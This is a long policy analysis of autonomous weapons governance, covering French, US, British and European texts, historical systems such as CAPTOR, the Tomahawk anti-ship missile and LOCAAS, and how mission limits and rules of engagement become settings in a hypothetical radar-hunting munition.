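In January 2020 the French armed forces minister asked the new Defence Ethics Committee for advice on autonomous weapons. Its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) divides these weapons into two groups.

The committee defines a *fully autonomous* lethal weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation, particularly those for engaging targets. It can go beyond the framework its commanders set and act without any human assessment of the situation. Commanders using a *partially autonomous* weapon assess the situation before assigning it tasks, such as identifying and engaging targets, within limits of time and space. A partially autonomous weapon must also have safeguards against failure, misuse, and commanders giving up their duties to assess the situation and report on it.

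The US definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether the weapon selects its own targets, while the French Defence Ethics Committee's depends on whether it can rewrite the terms of its mission. The radar-hunting munition selects its own target but cannot add signals to its library or enlarge its rectangle, so it is autonomous under the US definition and most likely only partially autonomous under the French one. The committee cites the Phalanx gun as an existing weapon that works inside a set framework.

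The French government had already renounced fully autonomous weapons, and the committee agreed, arguing that they would break the chain of command and give no assurance of complying with the law of war. A French parliamentary report had stated in 2020 that no such weapons yet existed. The ban therefore did not deprive France of any weapon it had, but it could constrain future weapons that learn during a mission.

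A permitted weapon could also become a forbidden one. The committee conceded that in exceptional cases a commander might find it acceptable for a weapon to override its specifications, if this gave an operational advantage. It therefore wanted the distinction to depend on technical and organisational safeguards as well as on proper use. If the safeguard is a software lock, an update could remove it.

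### A framework for every mission

For each mission, the committee wants commanders to define an "employment framework" that covers the target, limits on space and time, other constraints, and the rules for engagement. Having these in one place would make it harder for a staff officer to work from an outdated order.

Under the guideline, forces should never operate the weapon without such a framework, and the weapon "should never have the capacity to depart from it" unless the chain of command intervenes. Taken literally, this is the kind of guarantee that the American drafters removed from their main clause in 2023. The guideline makes more sense as a design goal, under which the weapon should have no mode that lets it extend its own mission, and tests should show that it stays within its limits.

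The committee adds several rules about changes:

- Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel it.
- In an emergency, the chain of command must be alerted and must explicitly approve any new framework.
- One weapon should not be able to give another a mission that departs from the original framework without prior approval.
- Commanders may modify a mission, but a change in the weapon's "field of employment" has to go through a formal technical and operational process.

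The last rule lets a commander change mission limits on her own authority, but changes to the domain of use must go through the formal process. She could move the rectangle across the desert, but the officer who wanted to use the munition over an untested port would have to wait for that process.

These rules are hard to meet with a munition that has no radio link. If headquarters widens the border zone while the munition is in the air, nobody can give it a new framework. The committee suggests constant communication, tracking, a means of aborting the mission, and self-destruction if contact is lost. These are examples, so a weapon would not necessarily need all of them.

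### Confidence as one of five guarantees

The committee would permit partially autonomous weapons only with five guarantees, which it calls command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence. Command means an unbroken chain of responsibility. Risk control includes technical and operational validation, along with feedback from use. Compliance means legal checks throughout the weapon's life, and competence means training for soldiers and awareness among the authorities.

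*Confidence* here means something close to assurance, and consists of formal tests of the critical automated functions, control over the weapon's hardware and software, and a clear allocation of responsibilities. The French Defence Ethics Committee writes that confidence in a system depends on its qualification and certification, and on assurance that it does only what it is designed to do. The greater a function's potential impact and the less people supervise it, the more thoroughly engineers should test it, which resembles the British rule of proportion. The chief of staff of the armed service concerned decides whether to put a weapon into service, after consulting the Chief of the Defence Staff.

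France also ties confidence to national control over the technology. A foreign-made seeker might pass every trial, but French engineers might still be unable to inspect its code or correct it during a war.

The guarantee of confidence would not stop the munition from attacking a captured radar that French troops had switched on, but the commander's duty to assess the situation might. The guarantee of competence covers her own beliefs about the weapon, because the committee wants training to counter blind trust and teach soldiers the system's limits.

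### What the French government adopted

The opinion is advisory. The committee informs political and military authorities and reports directly to the defence minister, as a member explained in War on the Rocks. The ministry first responded by promising to study the opinion carefully and by condemning the development, use or export of fully autonomous weapons, according to ActuIA, a French trade publication. The ministry does not appear to have formally adopted the committee's 25 guidelines since.

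The government has nevertheless taken up the main ideas in its diplomacy. In a working paper for the treaty talks in Geneva, France (2021) proposed that humans should always define and validate the rules of engagement and a precise framework for the mission. In a later submission to the UN, France (2024) uses the same division between fully and partially autonomous weapons and calls for a mission framework limited in time, space and objectives.

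The government's version is looser in one respect. The committee opposed any departure from the framework without involving the chain of command, while the government would have humans approve any "substantial" change to the mission's parameters. That could let a weapon make minor adjustments itself, and the government does not specify how large a change must be to count as substantial. These are diplomatic positions that show what France thinks states should do, but they do not bind a French commander as an order would.

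### A commander's right to doubt

The committee returned to the subject in January 2025 in the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the French Armed Forces*, which covers military AI in general, including programs that only advise. The opinion asks that every system have clearly defined uses, that engineers test, verify and approve it for those uses, and that they repeat the checks as the system and its uses change. France restated this principle almost word for word in a 2025 submission to the UN, so in this case the government did take up the committee's advice.

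Unusually, the opinion deals directly with what a commander believes. It says commanders and operators must be free to depart from the system's result, drawing on experience, intuition or discussion with their staff. If the result conflicts with their own reasoning, their doubt is legitimate, and they should check the facts where possible. The committee would support the commander who held back the munition after seeing two decoy trucks beside a clinic, however good the test record was.

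This protection works best when a person sees the system's result before an attack. If a program recommends a target, the commander can reject it. The radar-hunting munition, however, attacks the target it has matched without first showing it to anyone. The commander's doubts can affect the decision to launch and the limits she sets, but they can't stop an attack after launch unless she can call the weapon back.

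The committee does less to address unwarranted confidence. Training should prevent over-reliance on AI, and commanders should understand a system's limits, but no rule requires a commander without doubts to justify her confidence.

### NATO and other European states

Britain says that its principles for military AI, which require systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, are closely aligned with NATO's. In late 2024, a NATO board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. A shared certificate would help commanders in a coalition, who may have to use each other's weapons. Currently, if a British unit borrowed an American munition that uses AI, JSP 936 would require British officials to satisfy themselves that it met British policy. They could use American test results as evidence but would still have to make their own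 judgement.

In March 2024 Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway went further towards common limits by proposing elements of a treaty, which France attached to its UN submission. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "limited, anticipated and controlled" as the law of war requires. For other autonomous weapons, each state should evaluate reliability, understandability and predictability, using suitable testing, certification and training. States should also control or limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation.

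The radar-hunting munition could probably pass this test. Its commander can anticipate what kind of signal it will attack, where, and by when, even though she can't predict which radar it will hit. The limit on scale is a useful addition because a rectangle and a cut-off do not restrict how many munitions she may send. None of this binds the seven states unless they adopt it as a treaty or national policy.

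Twenty-eight countries backed a broader declaration at the Paris AI summit in 2025. According to France, they pledged not to authorise life-and-death decisions by an autonomous weapon that operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The declaration rules out this extreme case but does not specify how reliable a weapon must be before a commander may use it.

The table compares the main texts, including the American directive.

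| Text | Whose confidence | In what | Judged by whom | Outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 directive | Not specified; most likely the institution's | The weapon works in realistic conditions, keeps to its limits and seldom fails | Testers, and senior officials unless an exemption or waiver applies | The weapon breaks off or gets further input from its operator |
| Britain, JSP 936 | Not specified | Safe, secure and correct operation in a given context | Risk owners | The AI must behave safely; officials withdraw a system that exceeds acceptable bounds |
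| France, 2021 opinion (advisory) | Mainly the institution's | The weapon does only what it is designed to do | Those who run the formal tests, then the service's chief of staff | The chain of command must approve a new framework |
| Seven European states, 2024 proposal | Not specified | Reliability, understandability and predictability | Each state | Not specified |

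## How are the limits on a weapon's use set, and what happens at the edge?

The American, British and French texts all call for limits on what an autonomous weapon may attack, where and for how long. Someone has to turn each limit into software, a setting staff enter before launch, or an order to the crew. Which form it takes matters most after launch, when an order to the crew can't stop a munition that has no radio link.

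### Six kinds of limit

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, explains how the US military has traditionally restricted these weapons. Designers gave each weapon a library of approved targets, and it could search only within an assigned area and for an authorised time. Under Directive 3000.09, a modified weapon can also fall outside its earlier approval if the environments, enemy countermeasures or missions its developers had in mind have changed.

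| Limit | What holds the weapon to it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target library | Software that attacks only what matches a stored list | A decoy or a captured radar matches the list |
| Search area | The navigation system and a boundary that staff enter | Jamming shifts the weapon's estimate of its position |
| Duration | A clock and the fuel supply | The cut-off fails, or staff enter the wrong time |
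| Environment | Forecasts and planning, sometimes onboard sensors | Fog or shipping arrives after launch |
| Expected countermeasures | Intelligence about the enemy | The enemy does something the testers never tried |
| Permitted mission | Approvals, orders and training | A unit uses the weapon for another job |

Software can enforce the limits on target, area and time, because a weapon can compare a signal with a list, a position with a boundary and a clock with a cut-off. Even these limits need margins for error. Suppose jamming could throw off the radar-hunting munition's estimate of its position by up to a kilometre. To keep it inside the twenty-by-thirty-kilometre rectangle, staff would have to enter one of eighteen by twenty-eight, which would shrink the commander's search area by 16 per cent. If the error could reach two kilometres, the area would shrink by 31 per cent.

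The limits on environment, countermeasures and mission depend more on people. A ban on flying in ice has no effect after launch unless the munition has a sensor that detects ice, so planners check the forecast beforehand. Nobody can enter the enemy's countermeasures as a setting. Testers assume certain decoys and jammers, and their results hold only while the enemy uses nothing very different. The mission limit depends on the captain, because a shipboard gun approved only for defending its own ship works the same way if the captain sails towards another navy's drones to shoot them down.

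A limit in software keeps working when the crew is tired or the enemy jams the radio, but it covers only what engineers foresaw and sensors can measure. Planners setting limits for a mission can use knowledge that sensors can't provide, such as which village holds a market on Thursdays, but they may work from an old map. Using both kinds of limit can reduce the weaknesses of each. For example, engineers could cap every search at a thousand square kilometres and three hours, and planners could choose smaller figures for each mission. If an officer then typed 300 kilometres instead of 30 for the width of the search area, the software would reject the entry.

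Scharre concludes from the 2023 directive that the Department of Defense cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography, but the directive sets no maximum. The limits only have to be consistent with what the commander and operator intend, so a commander who means to search a whole sea for two days could satisfy the requirement. The danger would depend largely on what else is in the sea.

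### CAPTOR, a mine with few civilians in reach

In 1979 the US Navy fielded the CAPTOR ("encapsulated torpedo") mine, which was anchored to the deep ocean floor with its sonar pointing upwards. Its software filtered out surface ships so that it responded only to submarines. If it detected a hostile submarine in wartime, it would release a homing torpedo, with no human involvement after activation.

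Work thinks the risk of an unintended engagement with CAPTOR was extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at the depths where it operated, it reacted only to one type of acoustic signature, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them. Only the second of these reasons depends on how well the mine recognised its targets. If no civilians came within reach, even a mediocre sonar would rarely lead to an attack on them, and leaving the mine in place for another month would add little risk to them.

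The argument is weaker for neutral navies. A neutral submarine might cross a minefield that nobody had told its captain about, and the mine would have to distinguish it from a Soviet one by sound alone.

CAPTOR fits the usual description of an autonomous weapon, but because the American directive excludes mines, the Pentagon doesn't officially count it as one.

### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile and the growing circle

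If a missile takes a long time to arrive, the target ship may have moved away. In the early 1980s, the Navy addressed this problem with the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile. The crew fired it along a bearing towards the target's estimated position. If the missile found no ship there, it used radar to search the area the target could have reached at full speed since the launch.

The danger of such a search grows quickly with time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ship moves at 30 knots and its last known position is 30 minutes old. It could be up to 15 nautical miles away in any direction, within a circle of about 707 square nautical miles. If there are 0.02 civilian vessels per square nautical mile, the circle contains about 14 of them. If the missile has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each one for the target, the chance of at least one error is about 13 per cent (1 − 0.99^14).

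| Age of last sighting | Area (square nautical miles) | Civilian vessels | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 177 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 30 minutes | 707 | 14 | 13% |
| 60 minutes | 2,827 | 57 | 43% |
| 90 minutes | 6,362 | 127 | 72% |

Doubling the time doubles the radius, which quadruples the area and the number of civilian vessels in it. The expected number of errors therefore quadruples, from 0.14 to 0.57. The chance of at least one error rises a little less steeply, to 43 per cent, because some searches would involve several errors.

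The example assumes that the ship's last reported position was exact, that civilian vessels are evenly spread, that the missile examines every one of them, and that its errors are independent. Assuming that it examines every vessel makes the search look more dangerous than it would normally be, because a missile stops searching once it finds its target. If the missile always recognises the right ship and is equally likely to find it at any point in the search, the chance of hitting a civilian vessel first still rises from about 7 per cent after 30 minutes to about 24 per cent after an hour.

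The other assumptions could be wrong in either direction. A shipping lane through the circle could carry far more traffic than the average. If the seeker's errors all come from one type of ferry, a second missile sent to the same area would probably attack the same ferry.

Better information about the target can reduce errors as much as a better seeker. If a scout aircraft narrows the ship's course to a 90-degree arc, the search area after an hour shrinks from 2,827 square nautical miles to 707, and the chance of an error falls back to 13 per cent. To match this by improving only the seeker, engineers would have to cut its error rate from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent.

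The US Navy accepted this kind of search, perhaps because it expected to fire at Soviet warships in open ocean with little other traffic. It retired the missile without ever using it in combat, so there is no wartime record of how well the search worked.

### LOCAAS, which passed its tests but never entered service

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military wanted a weapon that could find ballistic missile launchers whose crews fired and then quickly drove off to hide. The result was LOCAAS, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System. According to Work, it could fly up to 70 miles, search a 62-square-mile box, and destroy any target that matched its library.

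That box is only about a fifteenth the size of the 707-square-nautical-mile circle at sea. But a search on land may pass many more objects that resemble the target. If the box contained two trucks per square mile, and the weapon had a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each for a launcher, a full search would have a 71 per cent chance of at least one error. (These figures are invented too.)

A small box also has limited military value, because a launcher that drives away at 30 miles an hour can leave a circle of 62 square miles in about nine minutes. Commanders would therefore have been tempted to search a wider area. Fuel was a poor safety limit on the search, since LOCAAS used less of it to reach closer targets and could then search a larger area.

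LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it. According to Work, this was because they worried that the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over a larger area or on a longer mission. A radio link would have let an operator decide whether the weapon should continue, but it would have cost more and created new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

Work treats the decision as evidence that the Pentagon will give up a promising weapon if it is too risky. The decision does suggest that good test results were not enough for the people who had to approve the weapon's use. But Work is a former senior official defending the department's record, and he gives no test results or error rates for outsiders to judge whether the leaders were right. Cost also played a part, because a LOCAAS with a radio link might have been acceptable if it had been cheaper.

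### When a weapon reaches its limits

Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. To apply this rule, the commander must define each limit precisely. Suppose the radar-hunting munition needs twenty seconds to dive and finds a radar ten seconds before the four o'clock cut-off. If the cut-off is the latest time for impact, the munition must not dive. If it is the latest time to start a dive, the munition may strike just after four, when the commander's scouts could already be approaching the radar.

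Ending an engagement is not always safe either. A munition that dives into a field is harmless only if the field is still as empty as when planners checked it. A shipboard gun that stops firing because an incoming missile is outside its approved conditions leaves the crew undefended. In such cases, human control may be a better fallback than stopping. Work notes that the American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis can quickly revert to human control, and that this is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

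Asking an operator helps only if the operator can add something. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, the US Army lawyer Christopher Ford observes that an Aegis operator deciding whether to fire relies entirely on the system's data, and asks whether such an operator adds value or just presses a button. An operator with a drone's photographs of the two decoy trucks beside the clinic could call off the attack, but one who sees only the munition's report of a match would have little reason to.

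Sometimes there is also no time to ask a human for approval. Work describes an American bomb that releases forty small submunitions, each of which takes only seconds to find a different vehicle to attack. Having a human approve each attack would take forty operators.

### When the enemy jams the link

If jamming cuts a weapon off from its operator when it reaches its limits, the weapon has to end the engagement. The directive requires it to obtain the operator's input before continuing, so a lack of response can't count as permission.

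But a weapon does not have to stop just because it loses the link. If the radar-hunting munition finds the right radar inside its rectangle at half past three, it can complete the engagement within its limits without asking anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that people expect such weapons to be useful where communications are poor or impossible. If they had to stop whenever they lost contact, an enemy could defeat them with a jammer.

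Whether a weapon should keep attacking after it loses its communications link depends on what the link was for. If officials approved a munition because an operator would catch most of the seeker's errors, it should stop attacking when the link fails, because it has lost that safeguard. If the munition passed its tests without an operator, and the link only lets the commander cancel the mission, it could reasonably continue. The commander would still have to accept before launch that she might not be able to call it back.

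A link can also be dangerous. If a weapon accepts radio permission to exceed its limits, an enemy who forges that permission could send it somewhere its commander never intended. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing (deceiving a system with false signals) and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce the chance that they lead to unintended engagements. A cautious design would let anyone with the right code narrow the limits or end the mission, but no one could widen the limits after launch. The commander would lose some flexibility, but a forged message could at worst waste the munition.

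The Senate committee's draft defence bill could settle some of these choices for the designers. The bill would require weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, according to the Arms Control Association. A munition can't transmit this data through heavy jamming, so lawmakers or the Pentagon would have to decide whether strict limits on target, area and time are an acceptable substitute while it is out of contact.

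### Can a weapon detect that it has left its domain of use?

A weapon can stop at a limit only if something on board detects that it has reached one. Time and position are fairly easy to measure, but it's much harder for a weapon to detect that conditions no longer resemble those of its tests. The munition that flew into freezing fog might have detected that it was losing speed, but without an ice sensor it could not have identified the cause.

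The directive implies that weapons should have some ability to detect when they leave their domain of use. The limits that trigger the duty to stop or ask include "environmental and operational constraints", and a weapon can't respond to a breach it doesn't detect. One of the department's AI principles also calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. But a weapon can leave its domain of use without causing unintended harm, and the directive doesn't separately require it to detect this.

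The directive's more detailed rules require institutions to monitor changes in the environment, data inputs and how forces use the weapon. Scharre connects this monitoring to the brittleness of AI, its tendency to fail in unfamiliar conditions. Monitoring might reveal that fishing boats along a coast have switched to a radar that resembles the enemy's. But it works over weeks or months, so it wouldn't help a munition that runs into fog one night.

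Simple onboard checks could help in some cases. The commander in the radar case expects about eight transmitters in her rectangle. Her staff could set the munition to abort if it detects more than twenty, which would stop it if a navigation fault carried it to a busy coast. But the enemy could switch on a few dozen cheap transmitters to make every munition abort. The check also wouldn't catch the two trucks beside the clinic. They would raise the count only to ten, and their signals would look exactly like those the munition was tested on.

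People therefore have to detect much of what the weapon can't. One of Work's proposed principles would require commanders to take appropriate action if they have evidence that a weapon is not performing as expected. If a munition sends no data back, that evidence may arrive only after the strike. If the commander has several munitions and enough time before dawn, she could launch one and wait for a drone to photograph what it hit before launching the others.

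### When a change requires new approval

A weapon's domain of use can also become out of date because someone changes the weapon or its job. A modified version of an approved weapon needs both senior approvals again if it differs so substantially that it falls outside the scope of the earlier review. The Department of Defense lists five kinds of difference. For the radar-hunting munition, they might look like this:

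- **Algorithms:** engineers replace the signal-matching software with a neural network.
- **Targets:** they add ships' radars to a library of land-based ones.
- **Environments:** a munition that testers flew over desert will now search ports.
- **Countermeasures:** an enemy who used to switch radars off now sets out decoys that copy them.
- **Missions:** a munition meant to clear the way for a single attack will now patrol a border every night.

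Scharre called this rule, new in 2023, "particularly consequential". It makes clear that approval for one version does not carry over to a very different one. However, the directive does not define "substantially". A working group of officials can advise on whether a particular weapon needs senior approval, but only if the organisation responsible for the weapon asks.

Smaller changes still require testing. After a weapon's initial operational tests, engineers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. They must also identify any new "operating states", such as searching, attacking or waiting for an operator. If an update changes how the weapon can move between states, the chief weapons tester may require new operational tests of the whole system. For instance, a very small code change might let a munition attack immediately after losing its link, when it previously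 had to check its position first, and this could make it much more dangerous.

Many small updates can also add up to a big change. The directive partly guards against this because its baseline for judging a modified weapon is the version officials approved, rather than the previous update. But this works only if someone keeps making the comparison.

The senior review rule applies to "modified versions" and "variants" of a weapon, so its wording does not clearly require a new review when only the enemy changes, for example by introducing a new decoy. The monitoring rules should lead to more tests, and commanders might have to stop using the weapon against that enemy in the meantime.

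Little public evidence shows how the Pentagon applies any of this. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through the senior review. Another spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore know of no case that shows how large a change must be to require senior review.

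### What combatant commanders must do

The directive makes combatant commanders responsible for using a weapon consistently with its design, testing, certification and approval, and with its doctrine, tactics and operator training. A mission can meet one of these conditions and not another. For example, officials may have approved a munition for use in mountains after successful tests there, but if the operators have trained only on flat ground, a mission there would not be consistent with their training.

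A waiver for urgent military need does not remove this duty. A regional commander who received the munition under such a waiver would still have no authority to send it over a port where nobody had tested it.

The duty falls on the combatant commander, who may be several levels above the brigade commander who orders the launch. She can keep to the tested conditions only if someone tells her what they were. The directive requires general training and doctrine, but it does not require anyone to give her a summary of the tests for the version she has received. A one-page list of the weather, terrain, targets and decoys used in testing would let her staff check the mission against them in a few minutes.

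Frequent updates to the weapons would make such a list harder to keep current. Vincent reports that the approved mission of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command includes a commitment to "operationalize adaptation". If the command's units adapt their weapons every few weeks, each new version could have a slightly different domain of use, and a brigade might have several versions in the same storeroom.

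## How do rules of engagement apply to a weapon that selects its own targets?

Even if the commander in the radar case knows which tests her munition passed, she may not know whether she is allowed to use it tonight, because that depends partly on her rules of engagement. Headquarters writes these orders for people, who can ask what a rule means or notice that it fits a situation badly. A munition only follows its settings, so someone has to turn the rules into settings before launch and decide what to do about the rules that no setting can express.

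### Where the rules come from

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) traces the rules to law, government policy and the needs of the mission. Its drafters, from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, wanted a guide that allies could use without exchanging classified orders. In the radar case, the ban on attacking a hospital comes from law, and the ban on strikes near the neutral border comes from policy. An order to leave one radar intact so that scouts can capture it comes from the needs of the mission.

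Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law of war but never looser. The law binds states and the individuals who fight for them, so headquarters can't waive it, but a government can ask its forces to do less than the law allows. For example, a commander may forbid any attack that will foreseeably harm civilians, or order troops to disable a target instead of destroying it. As Cole and colleagues explain, commanders can also restrict the rules they receive but can't authorise their forces to exceed them.

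The Department of Defense (2023) released the 2005 edition of the American standing rules of engagement under the Freedom of Information Act, with many classified passages removed. The Secretary of Defense approves these rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Combatant commanders can add rules for their region, and commanders at every level can tighten the approved rules if they notify the Secretary. The operations staff lead the drafting, with help from military lawyers, because the rules have to support the plan and comply with the law.

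The American standing rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a rule restricts it or the weapon needs higher approval. The Sanremo handbook takes the restrictive approach, under which forces may do only what the rules allow, apart from defending themselves. A target library is also restrictive, even when an American brigade uses the munition under permissive rules, because the munition attacks only what is on its list.

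Permissive rules of engagement do not expand the conditions in which a weapon may be used. Even if no rule of engagement forbids sending the munition over the port, where it has not been tested, the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons still prohibits it.

### Status, conduct and self-defence

Some rules of engagement allow an attack because of what the target is. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, American troops may attack it without waiting for it to do anything threatening. Other rules allow force only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. The Department of Defense's standing rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate.

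A rule based on status suits the radar-hunting munition because a match with its signal library can indicate a target's status. If the enemy's air-defence force is hostile and nobody else in the rectangle operates this model of radar, a correct match is enough to establish that the target is hostile. It is not enough when someone else has the same model, as with the captured radar that friendly troops switch on.

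It's much harder to judge conduct from a signal. In a tense week before the war, headquarters might permit force only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A radar then starts tracking an American aircraft along the border. Its crew may be about to fire, or they may be tracking it as they have tracked every aircraft for years. Engineers could program the munition to attack only when the radar switches to the mode that guides missiles, but the crew could still be running a drill. The standing rules require commanders to weigh intelligence, political and military factors and technical capabilities. Under those rules, "no list of actions" defines hostile intent in all cases, and that includes the munition's library of signals.

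American unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units. A weapon has no such right, but a ship's captain can use one to defend her crew. When she switches on an automatic gun, she decides in advance that anything flying fast and low straight at the ship counts as a threat. This works because few harmless objects behave that way. Deciding in advance would be reckless with slower aircraft, because American forces have to consider whether such an aircraft is civilian, in distress, hijacked or carrying a defector before firing on it in self-defence.

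### Positive identification

Even when a force is hostile, troops still need evidence that a particular object belongs to it. Positive identification is the degree of certainty about a target's identity that the rules require before an attack. Cole and colleagues' model rules name the permitted means of identification but do not set a required probability. One rule allows only visual identification, including through binoculars or a periscope. Another requires visual identification plus a chosen combination of other means, such as thermal imaging or intercepted signals.

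The radar-hunting munition's only sensor is an antenna, so it could not satisfy either rule by itself, however good its test results were. Headquarters would have to either adopt a rule that accepts a signal match or have someone see each radar before launch.

A second means of identification can greatly reduce the number of wrong attacks. Along the coast crowded with ships' radars, only about 70 in 100 of the munition's matches were right. Suppose engineers add a camera that confirms 90 in 100 target radars and wrongly confirms 5 in 100 other transmitters, and the munition attacks only when the camera confirms a match. If the errors of the two checks are independent, the expected number of correct attacks falls from 0.95 to about 0.86 and that of wrong attacks from 0.40 to 0.02, so about 98 in 100 attacks would be right.

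However, the munition misses about 14 real radars in 100 instead of 5. The sensors' errors may also not be independent, since a dummy radar with a working transmitter could fool both. In fog, the munition might not be able to attack at all.

### Turning the rules into settings

In *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), US Army lawyers expect fellow lawyers to learn what weapons can and cannot do, and operators to learn the legal limits on force, so that both "speak the same language". With an autonomous weapon, those limits also have to be translated into software.

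In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson, two officers who are professors at the US Naval War College, compare autonomous weapons to troops. They observe that a Marine platoon has flexibility in how it carries out a mission but stays within its commander's intent, the law and the rules of engagement. An autonomous system likewise works within preset limits. The comparison is good for limits such as area and time, but weaker where a rule needs interpretation. Marines ordered to attack a radar will stop if its crew walks out with their hands up, even if nobody mentioned surrender at the briefing. If the commander uses an autonomous munition instead, someone has to consider the possibility of surrender before launch.

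The table takes an invented set of rules for the night of the attack and shows what the brigade's staff could do with each.

| Rule | Setting in the munition | What people must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only the listed model of enemy air-defence radar | Signal library | Find out who else has that model |
| Attack only inside the brigade's area | Boundary | Allow for navigation errors |
| Attack only between two and four o'clock | Clock | Allow for the length of the dive |
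| Stay ten kilometres from the neutral border | Boundary | Check the distance against the latest order |
| Attack nothing within 500 metres of a protected site | Exclusion circles | Supply a current list of sites |
| Identify each target by its signal and one other means | Only with a second sensor | Otherwise, confirm each radar before launch |
| Attack other armed groups only if they show hostile intent | None | Keep the munition away from them |
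| Do not attack anyone who is surrendering | None | Judge whether a surrender is likely before four |
| Do not attack if the harm to civilians would be excessive | None | Judge the worst place and time at which it could strike |

The rule on protected sites is harder to apply than the border rule because the distance is measured from the site to the radar. The munition therefore has to estimate where the radar is and check that estimate against the circle around each listed site. With twelve sites, circles with a radius of 500 metres remove about 9 of the 600 square kilometres in the search area. If the estimate could be off by a kilometre, staff have to enter radii of 1.5 kilometres, which remove 85 square kilometres, or 14 per cent of the area. These figures assume that the circles don't overlap or cross the edge of the search area. Even the larger circles don't protect a site that is missing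 from the list, such as a clinic that opened last week.

A radar crew has no reliable way to signal surrender to the munition. The brigade could broadcast that crews who switch off their radars will be safe, and the munition would then not attack any radar that had gone silent. But crews also switch off their radars to hide and start transmitting again an hour later, and a crew that never heard the broadcast might surrender with its radar still running. The commander therefore has to use what else she knows, and if her scouts are already talking to one crew, she should exclude that site from the rectangle.

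The rule on excessive harm requires weighing expected harm to civilians against the military value of a strike, and that value can change during the night. Destroying the first radar might open a safe route for the aircraft, while destroying the fourth might add very little. The munition can't make this comparison. The commander can make it beforehand only by asking whether she would accept a strike anywhere the munition could reach, at any time before four, whatever it had already destroyed. If she wouldn't, she has to tighten the munition's settings or not launch it.

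The commander also has to be confident that staff have correctly translated the rules of engagement into the munition's settings. Tests can help show that the munition keeps to its settings, but not that an officer entered the right ones for the current rules. If an entry is missing, wrong or out of date, the munition can perform exactly as tested and still break the rules. A second officer who compares the entries with the written order could catch many such mistakes.

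### The munition under free, tight and hold

Air-defence units also receive a much shorter order, called a weapons control status, that sets how readily they may fire. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an essay on autonomous weapons, gives the usual definitions:

- **Weapons free:** engage any target not positively identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** engage only targets positively identified as hostile.
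- **Weapons hold:** engage only in self-defence or under a specific order.

Suppose that, besides the four enemy radars, the commander's rectangle contains one friendly transmitter and three civilian ones.

Taken literally, weapons free permits attacks on both the enemy radars and the civilian transmitters. A munition that attacked everything it could not identify as friendly, and failed to recognise the friendly transmitter 5 times in 100, would make 7.05 attacks on average. About 43 per cent of them would hit something other than an enemy radar. A human crew would hold fire at an object it knew to be civilian, because the law and the other rules of engagement still apply under weapons free.

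The approved munition would not attack everything that isn't friendly either, because its library contains only one model of radar, and a "weapons free" order doesn't change what it was tested to do. To make it attack that broadly, engineers would have to give it a new set of targets, which would take it outside its approval.

The munition already works much as weapons tight requires, provided headquarters accepts a signal match as positive identification. At the error rates given earlier, it would make an average of 3.8 correct attacks and 0.04 wrong ones. If headquarters requires a second means of identification and nobody can supply it, the munition is not launched.

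Under weapons hold, the munition can search and report, but it needs a specific order before it attacks. A version without a radio link can't receive an order in the air, so the launch order would have to be specific enough. That order should name a particular radar. If an order to attack any radar of a certain model were enough, weapons hold would offer no more protection than weapons tight. With a particular radar named, the munition would be working as a semi-autonomous weapon.

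The munition behaves the same way under "weapons free" and "weapons tight". Under "weapons hold", it either waits for a person's decision or stays on the ground. A commander who moves from free to tight may believe she has reduced the risk from the weapon when its behavior has not changed.

### When the rules change after launch

American headquarters number their rules-of-engagement messages, and staffs must ensure that the whole force uses only the latest one. The Department of Defense's standing rules include sample messages for a fictional border conflict. One requires American forces to stay at least 50 nautical miles from two coasts, and a later one lifts the limit. A ship's crew can apply such a change as soon as the message arrives, but a munition without a communications link keeps operating under the old limit until its flight ends.

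The danger comes from changes that make the rules stricter. The munition launches at two o'clock. At half past two, an enemy battery agrees to surrender at three, and headquarters orders its forces not to attack the battery. If the munition has a communications link, the staff can remove the battery's position from its search area or cancel the flight. Without a link, the munition may strike the battery at ten past three, even though its seeker, clock and navigation are all working as tested.

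The longer the flight, the more likely this is to happen. If headquarters issues a relevant restriction once a day on average, at random times, one has about an 8 per cent chance of arriving during a two-hour flight, but only a 2 per cent chance during a half-hour flight. Over thirty two-hour flights, the brigade should expect two or three restrictions to arrive mid-flight. The commander can reduce the risk by launching closer to the target area and setting an earlier cut-off. She can also tell headquarters when the last munition will be down, so that officers negotiating a surrender can schedule the surrender for after four o'clock.

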